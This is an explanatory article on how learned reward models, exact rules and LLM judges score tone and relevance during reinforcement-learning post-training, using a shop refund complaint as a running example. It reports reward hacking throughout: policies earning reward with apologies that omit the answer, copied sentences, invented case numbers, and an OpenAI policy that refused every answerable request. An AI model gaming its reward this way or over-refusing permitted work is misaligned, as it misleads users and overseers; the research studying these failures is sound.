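# Learned rewards and LLM judges for tone and relevance: how they work and how they fail

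## What does it mean to reward a model for tone or relevance?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each token at random according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. It learns those probabilities by training to predict existing text. Developers then change them in a phase called post-training to make the model useful in conversation. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that replies with high rewards become more likely. Researchers call the model under training the *policy*.

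Rewarding a policy for tone or relevance means making its reward depend on how a reply sounds or whether it deals with what the person wrote. *Tone matching* means writing a reply whose formality, warmth and mood suit the message or a stated style. *Reply relevance* is how well a reply addresses what the message asked or needed. Developers use various names for these aims. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, lists "emotional intelligence" as a training objective and explains it as producing replies that are empathetic, insightful and close in style to natural human communication. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a reward model for its R1 system to assess "the utility and relevance of the response", according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

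A customer might write to a shop: "Third time I'm asking. My refund was due on 3 March. Where is it?" The policy must answer briefly, calmly and relevantly. It can see from the order record that the customer's bank returned the payment on 3 March and that the shop sent it again this morning. A good reply might be: "I'm sorry you had to ask three times. Your bank returned the refund on 3 March. We sent it again this morning." The reply "Refund reissued today" is relevant, but curt for someone who has already written twice. "Thank you so much for reaching out! We truly understand how frustrating this must be" is warm but doesn't answer the question.

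### The training loop

During training, the policy receives this message and samples several replies, which differ because tokens are chosen partly at random. A scoring procedure gives each reply a reward. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in replies that scored well and lowers it for those in replies that scored badly. The slightly changed policy then moves on to other messages, and the process repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

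The reward is a number with no reason attached. If a reply scores well because it states where the money is, and it also opens with "I'm sorry", the update makes both features more likely. Separating the feature that earned the score from the incidental one requires comparing many replies, and this works only if the scores depend on the right feature.

### Where the score comes from

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of reward: rules, trained reward models and LLM judges.

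An exact rule is an ordinary program. For mathematics, DeepSeek's program compared the policy's final answer with the known one, and for code it ran the policy's program against test cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a rule returns the same score every time, immediately and almost for free. For the refund message, a rule could count the words or check that the reply contains a date, but it could not compute whether the reply is calm.

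A *reward model* is a neural network that reads a message and a reply and outputs a number. Developers train it on preferences, usually people's choices between two replies to the same message, so that the preferred reply gets the higher number. It can then score any reply, including replies unlike those it learned from. The guide warns that such a model is only an approximation, and that the policy can find replies it scores too highly.

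An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or compares replies by following written instructions. The instructions for the refund case might ask for a mark from 0 to 9 for calmness, or a yes or no on whether the reply explains where the refund is. They often include a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes the judge and rubric as together turning a fuzzy preference into a single number. Running a judge can take a lot of compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used judges that write out their reasoning before giving a mark, and had to set aside as many machines for the judge as for the training.

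Developers combine these sources. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rules for format and instruction following, a language model that scores replies against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences for requests that have no reference answer. The GLM-5 team also combines all three and explains why. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can express. Reward models score replies consistently and efficiently, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. The team says judges are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more. It is hard to say how common the practice is. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on four production systems, and adds that developers often document them only in part.

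### Proxy reward and gold score

The shop wants customers to get a calm and useful answer, but no program can measure that directly, so training uses a substitute score called the *proxy reward*. A *gold score* is a more trusted measure that is not used in training, such as ratings from experienced support staff who read a sample of the replies. *Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy reward through features that do not serve the intended aim. For example, a policy might learn that the judge scores apologies highly, and write replies that apologize but leave out the refund.

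Human ratings are expensive, so experimenters often substitute a stronger model for human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as their gold standard. They used it to label pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised policies against the small models while tracking the large model's score. This let them measure overoptimisation, which is training past the point where the gold score starts to fall. However, the gold score only measures agreement with one particular model, which has faults of its own.

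### Best-of-n and KL divergence

A score can improve replies without any training of the policy. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 8, the shop would generate eight answers to the refund message and send the top one. Customers would then see replies with more of whatever qualities raise the score.

*KL divergence* measures how far such a lean has gone. Take a reply that the new policy has just written, and ask how much more probable it is under the new policy than under the starting one. The average of the logarithm of that ratio, over many replies from the new policy, is the KL divergence:

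$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

The divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the starting policy opened 10% of its replies to complaints with an apology and the trained one opens 40% that way. For this choice alone, the divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The divergence for whole replies includes every such shift in wording, but it doesn't measure whether the shifts were improvements.

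Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.2 nats for eight samples and only about 10 for 60,000. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain in score. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much two different methods have optimized.

Many training runs include a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the starting policy. The reasoning, according to Ackermann and colleagues, is that developers build the reward model from replies the starting policy wrote, so its scores should stay accurate as long as new replies resemble those. The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. Its weight varies widely. DeepSeek set it at 0.001 for R1, and the GLM-5 team removed the term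 from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement.

### Group-relative training

An algorithm needs some standard for what counts as a high score. A mark of 6 is good for a hard message and poor for an easy one. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the score to expect. Shao and colleagues proposed a cheaper standard in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of replies to the same message, and the algorithm compares each reply with the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

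$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

The result, A, is the reply's *advantage*. Training makes every token of the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is proportional to the size of the advantage, within limits that keep each update small.

For example, the policy might write eight replies to the refund message, with a judge scoring each accepted reply 1 and each rejected reply 0. If the judge accepts one, the mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.875. Dividing by 7 (one less than the number of replies, as is usual for a sample) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.354. The accepted reply has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected reply has an advantage of about −0.35. If the judge accepts four, the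 mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.535, and each accepted reply has an advantage of about 0.94.

| Replies accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted reply | Advantage of each rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

Some papers, such as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), divide by the full group size instead, which turns 2.47 into 2.65 and 0.94 into 1.00. The ratio between the two cases is the same in either form. A lone accepted reply gets more than two and a half times the advantage of one accepted along with three others. When all eight replies receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the group contributes little or nothing to learning.

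This weighting makes sense if the scores are right, since a rare success on a hard message is more informative than a common one. But the arithmetic is the same when the score is wrong. Suppose the judge rejects seven honest attempts as too blunt and accepts only the eighth reply, which is effusive and never mentions where the money is. That reply gets an advantage of 2.47, and the policy moves toward writing similar replies. The advantage of a single accepted reply grows with the size of the group. It would be 3.75 among the 16 replies per question that DeepSeek sampled for R1, and 7.9 among the 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

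Graded scores do not remove the problem. Liu and colleagues had their judges mark replies from 0 to 9 and averaged over the judge's probabilities for each mark, so a reward could fall between whole numbers. Suppose seven refund replies score 7.0 and one scores 7.1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so the reply at 7.1 again gets 2.47, as if the judge had accepted it and rejected all the others. That tenth of a mark may be only noise in the judge's scoring. Some variants of GRPO, including the one Ackermann and colleagues use, leave out the division, so a small difference in score stays small.

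### Scoring a finished model and training one

Developers also use reward models and judges to evaluate models after training, where errors have different consequences than they do during training. Suppose a judge has a *false-positive rate* of 5%, meaning that it accepts one bad reply in twenty, and a policy has not yet learned to write any good replies to messages like the refund complaint. An evaluation using this judge would show that 5% of the replies are acceptable when the true figure is zero, an error that would affect few decisions.

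If the same judge scores replies in groups of eight during training, and its mistakes are independent, about 66% of the groups contain no accepted reply and add nothing to the learning signal. About 28% contain exactly one, which gets the advantage of 2.47, and about 6% contain two or more. Every accepted reply in this run is a mistake, so the entire learning signal comes from the judge's errors. If those errors share a feature, such as a profuse apology, the policy will produce that feature more often, and the share of bad replies that the judge accepts will rise above the 5% measured initially.

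A judge's record as an evaluator is therefore a weak guide to its value in training. Liu and colleagues measured how well judges' marks on a fixed set of replies agreed with those of a stronger model, then trained policies against the same judges. This agreement did not accurately reflect how useful the judges were for training. A survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, similarly argues that accuracy at telling good answers from bad may not match performance in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. Experience with judges in one role also transfers poorly to the other. According to *Judging the Judges*, earlier work on panels of several judges appears to have used them only for evaluation. The paper uses such a panel in training and makes disagreement among the judges part of the reward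 signal.

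## When is an exact rule enough, and where does it fail?

Exact rules are attractive because they need no raters or second model, and customer service still uses them. According to *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), customer-service evaluation relies mainly on automatic metrics and qualitative assessment.

### Rules for tone

The simplest tone rules count things on the surface of a reply. A program can look for words from a list of polite, angry or formal terms, count exclamation marks and emoji, or work out the average sentence length. Readability formulas combine two such counts. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

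$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formula gives a grade of about 1.8 to the good reply to the refund complaint, "I'm sorry you had to ask three times. Your bank returned the refund on 3 March. We sent it again this morning." It rates "Stop asking. You will get it when you get it" as easier, with a grade of about −0.7. The formula measures difficulty rather than tone, and rude sentences are often short.

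Function-word matching compares the reply with the message on their use of pronouns, articles, prepositions and similar small words, which reflect style more than content. The usual procedure, which *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) describes, calculates the percentage of each text's words that fall in each of nine function-word classes. It scores each class as 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the two texts' percentages, and averages the nine scores. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) applies the same formula to length. A 15-word reply to the 14-word refund complaint has a length match of 1 − 1/29, or 0.97. A rule can also compare the reply with a reference reply. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) computes 20 fixed style features for each and averages the squared differences.

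A closer match does not always mean a better tone. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely a reply is to use a class of function word when the previous turn used it. In 5,000 English conversations with ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the average increase was 0.068 for the model and 0.035 for its users. People writing to other people scored between 0.02 and 0.04. The model already matched about twice as much as people do, and a reward for matching would push it further, though newer models may differ. Studies of counselling disagree about whether good sessions show more matching or less, and *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025) notes that people may think worse of a speaker whose adaptation seems insincere.

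### Rules for relevance

A keyword rule computes the share of the message's words that also appear in the reply. Most other relevance measures score a reply by its similarity to a *reference reply* that a person or a strong model has written in advance.

BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation, compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes pₙ, the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares and lowers the result if the reply is shorter than the reference:

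$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

ROUGE is a family of measures for summaries. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the score is 2L/(c + r), where c and r are the lengths of the reply and the reference in words.

Embedding measures try to get past exact wording. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a word or a text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, u and v:

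$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Embedding similarity falls between an exact rule and a learned score, because its formula is fixed but a network learned the numbers it compares from text. It needs no training on judgements of replies. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a study of replies to online reviews, explains that BERTScore applies the comparison token by token and adds up the similarities.

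BERTScore tends to fall in a narrow band. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a study of story generation, average BERTScores for 32 system configurations ran from 8.0 to 9.1 on a ten-point scale, while an LLM judge's averages ran from 3.3 to 9.4. The two rankings of the systems agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But a group-relative algorithm that divides by the standard deviation would turn even tiny differences in BERTScore into advantages as large as those from wide differences.

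### Two replies to the refund message

The good reply above is the reference, and the policy might write two others. The empty reply is "I'm sorry you had to ask three times. Your refund was due on 3 March." The helpful reply is "Apologies for the delay. Your bank rejected our first payment, so a second went out earlier today."

| Measure (ignoring case and punctuation) | Empty reply | Helpful reply |
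|---|---|---|
| Contains "refund" and "3 March" | yes | no |
| Words of the message that recur | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| BLEU against the reference | 0.41 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L against the reference | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The empty reply repeats what the customer already knows and doesn't say where the money is. It still scores well, because 13 of its 15 words appear in the same order in the reference. The helpful reply answers the question, but the only words it shares with the reference in the same order are "your bank". It has no three-word run in common with the reference, so one of the four shares that BLEU multiplies is zero, which makes its BLEU score zero. If both replies were in the same training group, using any of these four measures as the reward would make the empty one more likely.

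An embedding measure would probably give the helpful reply a higher score than ROUGE-L does, because "payment" and "refund" occur in similar contexts. It would also give the empty reply a high score, for the same reason as ROUGE-L.

### Why the same words can deserve different scores

One cause is that a conversation allows many appropriate responses, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026). The shop could explain the returned payment in hundreds of ways, but a reference contains only one. A single word can also reverse the meaning while leaving most of the overlap intact. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives an example where the reference speaker says yes, she loves going to Disney World every year. Changing "Yes" to "No" leaves a BLEU score of 89 out of 100. In the paper's other example, the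 reference speaker enjoys visiting Disney World annually, and a friendly agreement in different words scores only 3.

A word list can also misread tone. It would class the refund complaint as neutral, because the irritation is in "Third time" and the message contains no angry word. Sarcasm causes a worse error. "Great, another week without my money. Brilliant service" contains two words of praise, so a rule that used the list to match the message's mood would favour a cheerful reply.

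The right tone also depends on who is speaking and what came before. "No problem, these things happen" is gracious from the customer but insulting from the shop. "Refund reissued today" would be an adequate answer to a first enquiry, but not to a third. A rule that uses only the reply's text must give the same words the same score, so it can't be right in every context. A programmer could add conditions for the sender and the number of earlier messages, but would need another condition for every other fact that affects tone.

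### How well overlap measures track human ratings

The best-known test is in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016). It used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five replies to each. A person wrote one reply, three dialogue models wrote one each, and the fifth was drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest, then compared the remaining ratings with each measure's scores. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

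| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity of averaged word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic measures had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. When the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the", the 0.36 correlation on Twitter fell to 0.20. In one example involving tone, a Twitter user says they have never felt sadder and offers to explain why, and the proposed reply is "i know, i 'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" The embedding measures scored this reply highly, but the human raters did not. The researchers suspect it scored well because the embedding of "happy" is close to that of "welcome", a word in the reference.

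That study used 100 replies per dataset, one reference for each conversation, and models and embeddings that are now obsolete. More recent comparisons that include LLM judges reach similar results for open-ended text. In *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025), three people rated the correctness of 22 models' answers to 254 Arabic questions. The average correlation with the human ratings was 0.11 for ROUGE, 0.13 for BLEU, 0.18 for BERTScore and 0.92 for an LLM judge. The judge had an advantage because another prompt had first extracted the short answer from each reply. With the same extraction, ROUGE rose only to 0.33 and BERTScore to 0.35. In creative writing, both ROUGE and BLEU correlated negatively with the human ratings. The model that ranked first on the overlap measures wrote tersely, and the judge ranked it in the bottom third.

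These ratings concern correctness, which is easier for a judge to assess than tone. In Zhang and Traum's study of 20 casual dialogues, overlap measures had average correlations of −0.01 to 0.19 with two human raters' scores for overall quality. Two LLM judges reached 0.29 to 0.54, and the two human raters agreed with each other at 0.44. For style, *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.35 between human ratings and those of its best judge, Claude Opus 4.5. LLM judges match human ratings better than overlap measures do here, but not well enough to trust without checking.

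Overlap works better where the wording of a good answer is predictable. *BenGER* (2026) reports that grades for German legal answers correlate at 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE, but only 0.32 with sentence embeddings. Some of the agreement arises because the graders and the measures used the same model solution. Air traffic control has prescribed phrases, and in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), word overlap was the only kind of automatic measure that tracked the ratings of either the human or the LLM judge. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) finds that conventional metrics beat LLM judges at scoring summaries of code.

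The strongest evidence for overlap comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They took 889 pairs of chatbot replies in which real users had chosen the one they preferred, and had nine language models each write a reference reply to every request. With five of these references, BLEU gave the users' choice the higher score in 74.2% of pairs. Always picking the longer reply matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time, and two trained reward models matched it about 77% of the time. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU fell to 60.9%, which is worse than picking the longer reply. Using several good references makes up for much of the variety in acceptable replies that caused BLEU to fail in 2016.

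Chang and colleagues then trained policies with BLEU as the reward. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when it was trained with a reward model. Two annotators judged the BLEU-trained replies at least as good as the reward-model-trained ones in 67.5% and 52.5% of 120 comparisons. However, the comparison is weak evidence about tone, because the researchers first removed openers that could reveal which model wrote a reply. About 27% of the BLEU-trained replies had opened with "Certainly!" and 35% of the others with "Sure!". The method also needs a capable model to have already written a good reply to every message, so the shop would still face the hard judgement about tone when preparing those references.

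### Choosing between a rule and a judgement

Some requirements are exact. The shop may want replies of at most 60 words, in the customer's language, with a case number in a fixed format and without the phrase "we truly understand". A program can check all of this quickly and consistently, and when a reply fails, a developer can find the line of code that rejected it. Even BLEU, which requires more computation than a word count, was up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters in Chang and colleagues' tests.

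Policies can also learn to exploit these rules. A ban on "we truly understand" still allows "we really do understand", and an invented case number in the right format passes a format check. Because the rule accepts the trick every time, training reliably reinforces it. But the fault is easy to diagnose, and the developer can catch invented case numbers by checking them against the order record.

A criterion belongs in an exact check if two people could apply it identically from its text alone, and in a judged score if they couldn't. Two people could apply "at most 60 words" identically once the text says whether "3 March" counts as one word or two, but to apply "the reply is calm" they would have to agree on what calm means when the customer is on a third message. In the 2016 study, the volunteers who rated appropriateness had a median agreement of about 0.55 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect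 agreement and 0 is chance). If people read a criterion differently, a programmer who writes an exact check for it has to pick one reading, and the policy will learn that one.

An exact rule is enough when the shop wants exactly what the rule checks, such as a text message within a length limit. It fails when it checks for words that are only a sign that the reply answers the customer. Two people would always agree on whether a reply contains "refund" and "3 March", but a reply can contain both and still say nothing useful. Agreement alone therefore doesn't justify a reward, and a person or a model has to read the reply.

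## How is a learned or judged score made?

A reward model gets its scores from people's judgements of earlier replies, and an LLM judge gets them from written instructions.

### From choices to a reward model

People usually judge replies by choosing between them. A rater reads the customer's message and two or more replies, and picks the best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried marks out of ten, which would seem to carry more information. They found that two good raters often used the scale differently, and that raters shifted their standards as the policy's writing changed. A strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two replies is better.

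To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*. Each reply has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the reply that explains the returned payment and 0.4 to "Refund reissued today". The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that people will choose the first reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69.

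Training compares such predictions with what raters chose. The *negative log-likelihood* of a choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the rater chose the first reply, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose the curt one, which the model gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs, and choices that the model gave a low probability have more effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

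The network is normally a language model whose final layer has been replaced. The old layer computed a probability for every possible next token, and the new one computes a single number from the same internal representation. Training on choices therefore starts from a network that has already learned a lot about language.

Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the rater's choice exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't by itself mean that a reply is good. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. The size of a difference can be more seriously misleading, because it reflects how consistently people choose one reply, not how much better that reply is. If 99 in 100 raters prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting difference is 4.6. If 69 in 100 prefer a reply that locates the refund,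 it is 0.8. A policy trained on these scores would get more reward for correct spelling than for answering the question.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put replies in the right order, and that developers can train one with an ordinary binary classifier instead of a Bradley-Terry model. The right order is enough for best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring reply however small its lead. GRPO also uses the gaps between scores. Three replies scored 1, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1, 0 and 1. If the scores are 1, 2 and 10, the order is the same, but the middle reply's advantage falls to −0.47 and training makes that reply less likely.

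### What a choice leaves out

A rater's choice, like a reward, doesn't include the reason for it. The rater may have preferred the reply that explains the returned payment for its content, its apology or its length, and the loss is the same in each case. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that reward models trained this way tend to learn surface features that accompany the preferred replies. If the informative replies in the shop's data are usually the apologetic ones too, the reward model can't learn from the data which quality matters.

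*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem at OpenAI. Raters scored replies to requests that the policy should refuse and requests that it should answer. Only a third of the answerable requests came with a refusal as an example of a bad reply. The reward model gave refusals of answerable requests almost the same score as helpful answers, and the first policy trained against it refused every answerable request in the evaluation. The safety data that caused this failure made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team replaced some of the weaker replies with refusals, and the next policy no longer refused everything.

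A single score also assumes that people's preferences fit on one scale. RLHF Book objects that preferences drift, depend on context and can form cycles. For example, no set of three scores could reproduce a cycle in which raters prefer a short refund reply to a warm one because the customer is impatient, the warm reply to a detailed one because the customer is upset, and the detailed reply to the short one because the customer wants an explanation.

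*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on which replies the raters saw. Suppose raters' preferences among three replies form a circle, and 70% of raters agree with each preference, including one for a short reply over a warm one. If the three pairings are equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three replies the same score. If nearly all the pairs compare the short reply with the warm one, the short reply scores about 0.85 higher. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but a policy trained on the second set of scores would learn to be brief.

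### An early case: happy and vivid writing

Ziegler and colleagues used a learned reward to change a model's style. They gave a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters short excerpts from books and had it write the next 24 tokens. For one policy, raters chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and for another the most vividly descriptive. Each rater picked from four continuations, which made better use of the time spent reading the excerpt. The team therefore used a form of the model that handles more than two options, where the probability of choosing continuation b is

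$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The main policies used about 5,000 human choices for each style. Raters then compared continuations of 1,024 new excerpts, with the majority of three raters deciding each comparison. They preferred the trained policy to the original model in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. Raters also preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time over one trained to score well on a ready-made sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews.

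These are good results from noisy data. When two raters saw the same four happy continuations, they picked the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Two of the researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time. However, the same pool of raters made the training choices and judged the results, so the comparison shows that the policy learned what these raters rewarded, which may differ from what the researchers wanted.

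The same paper contains an example of such a difference. Using 60,000 choices, the team trained policies to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The policies learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 98% of the sentences in their news summaries. Raters still preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time on news and 96% on Reddit. The team had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

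In the style experiments, the reward reflected only raters' judgments of happiness or vividness, while the KL penalty kept the continuations coherent and on topic. When the researchers dropped the penalty in a test with the review classifier, the policy produced exclamation marks and repeated words. A shop that rewarded only calmness would also need the penalty, or another part of the score, to keep its replies relevant.

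One accident showed how much else the reward model had learned. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever raters liked least. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language. The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote only such text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run, so they discovered the problem only after it finished. They suggest letting any rater stop the training, as Toyota workers can stop a production line.

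### Asking a language model for a score

A developer with no preference data can prompt a language model to judge replies instead. Wolfe describes the common formats in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. In the simplest, the judge scores one reply at a time, for example from 1 to 5 for calmness. Scoring eight replies takes only eight calls to the judge. But many replies get the same score on a short scale, and if all eight do, GRPO has no differences to learn from.

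In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. This can distinguish between replies that would both have received a 4 if scored separately. Eight replies form 28 pairs, and developers often run each pair in both orders in case the judge favours the reply shown first or second, which makes 56 calls to the judge.

Comparing every reply with one fixed reply brings the number back down to 16. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate the fixed reply with the policy itself, choosing the most probable token at every step. A sampled reply gets a reward of 1 if it beats the fixed reply in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in only one, and 0 if it loses in both. The fixed reply should improve during training because it comes from the current policy.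 A reward of 1 therefore means that the sampled reply is better than what the policy would normally write, but early in training it may still not be good enough to send.

The judge can also use a fixed reference answer from an expert as a guide when scoring the policy's reply.

### Averaging over possible marks

A judge that gives a mark of 4 has also computed a probability for each of the other marks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure called G-Eval, which has the judge write out its evaluation steps and then averages the marks, weighted by these probabilities:

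$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot P(s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} P(s)}$$

A judge might give one refund reply a probability of 0.1 for a mark of 3, 0.6 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, and another reply 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same marks. The replies tie if the score is the most probable mark, which is 4 for both, but not if it is the average, which is 4.2 for the first and 3.8 for the second. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two methods, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

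The same study found that judges were usually less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning first; the average did better without it in 30 of 40 cases. But Wolfe recommends asking for an explanation because it improves accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge that has just written reasons for a 4 puts almost all its probability on 4, which leaves little to average. A developer can test both versions on replies that people have already rated.

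### Scoring with a rubric

A single mark for "quality" leaves the judge to decide how much calmness matters compared with an answer. A rubric takes that decision away from the judge by listing the criteria and their weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The judge sets g to 1 for each feature that it finds in the reply and to 0 for the others, and a program computes

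$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score adds the weight of every positive criterion a reply meets to the absolute weight of every negative one it avoids. Dividing this total by the sum of all the absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

The shop's rubric might have four criteria, with weights whose absolute values add up to 10. A polite reply might be "I'm sorry you had to ask three times. We're taking care of your refund." A blunt one might be "Your bank returned the refund on 3 March. We sent it again this morning."

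| Criterion | Weight | Blunt reply | Polite reply | Polite reply, misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says where the refund is | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Acknowledges the repeated contact | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Matches the brief register | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds an unrelated promotion | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The polite reply doesn't say where the refund is, so it should score 0.5. A judge might reason that if the shop is taking care of the refund, the shop must have it, and mark the first criterion as met. The reward would then rise to 1.0, higher than the reward for the reply that gives the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues call this error "implicit-as-explicit", and it made up about a third of the wrongly credited criteria in their experiments.

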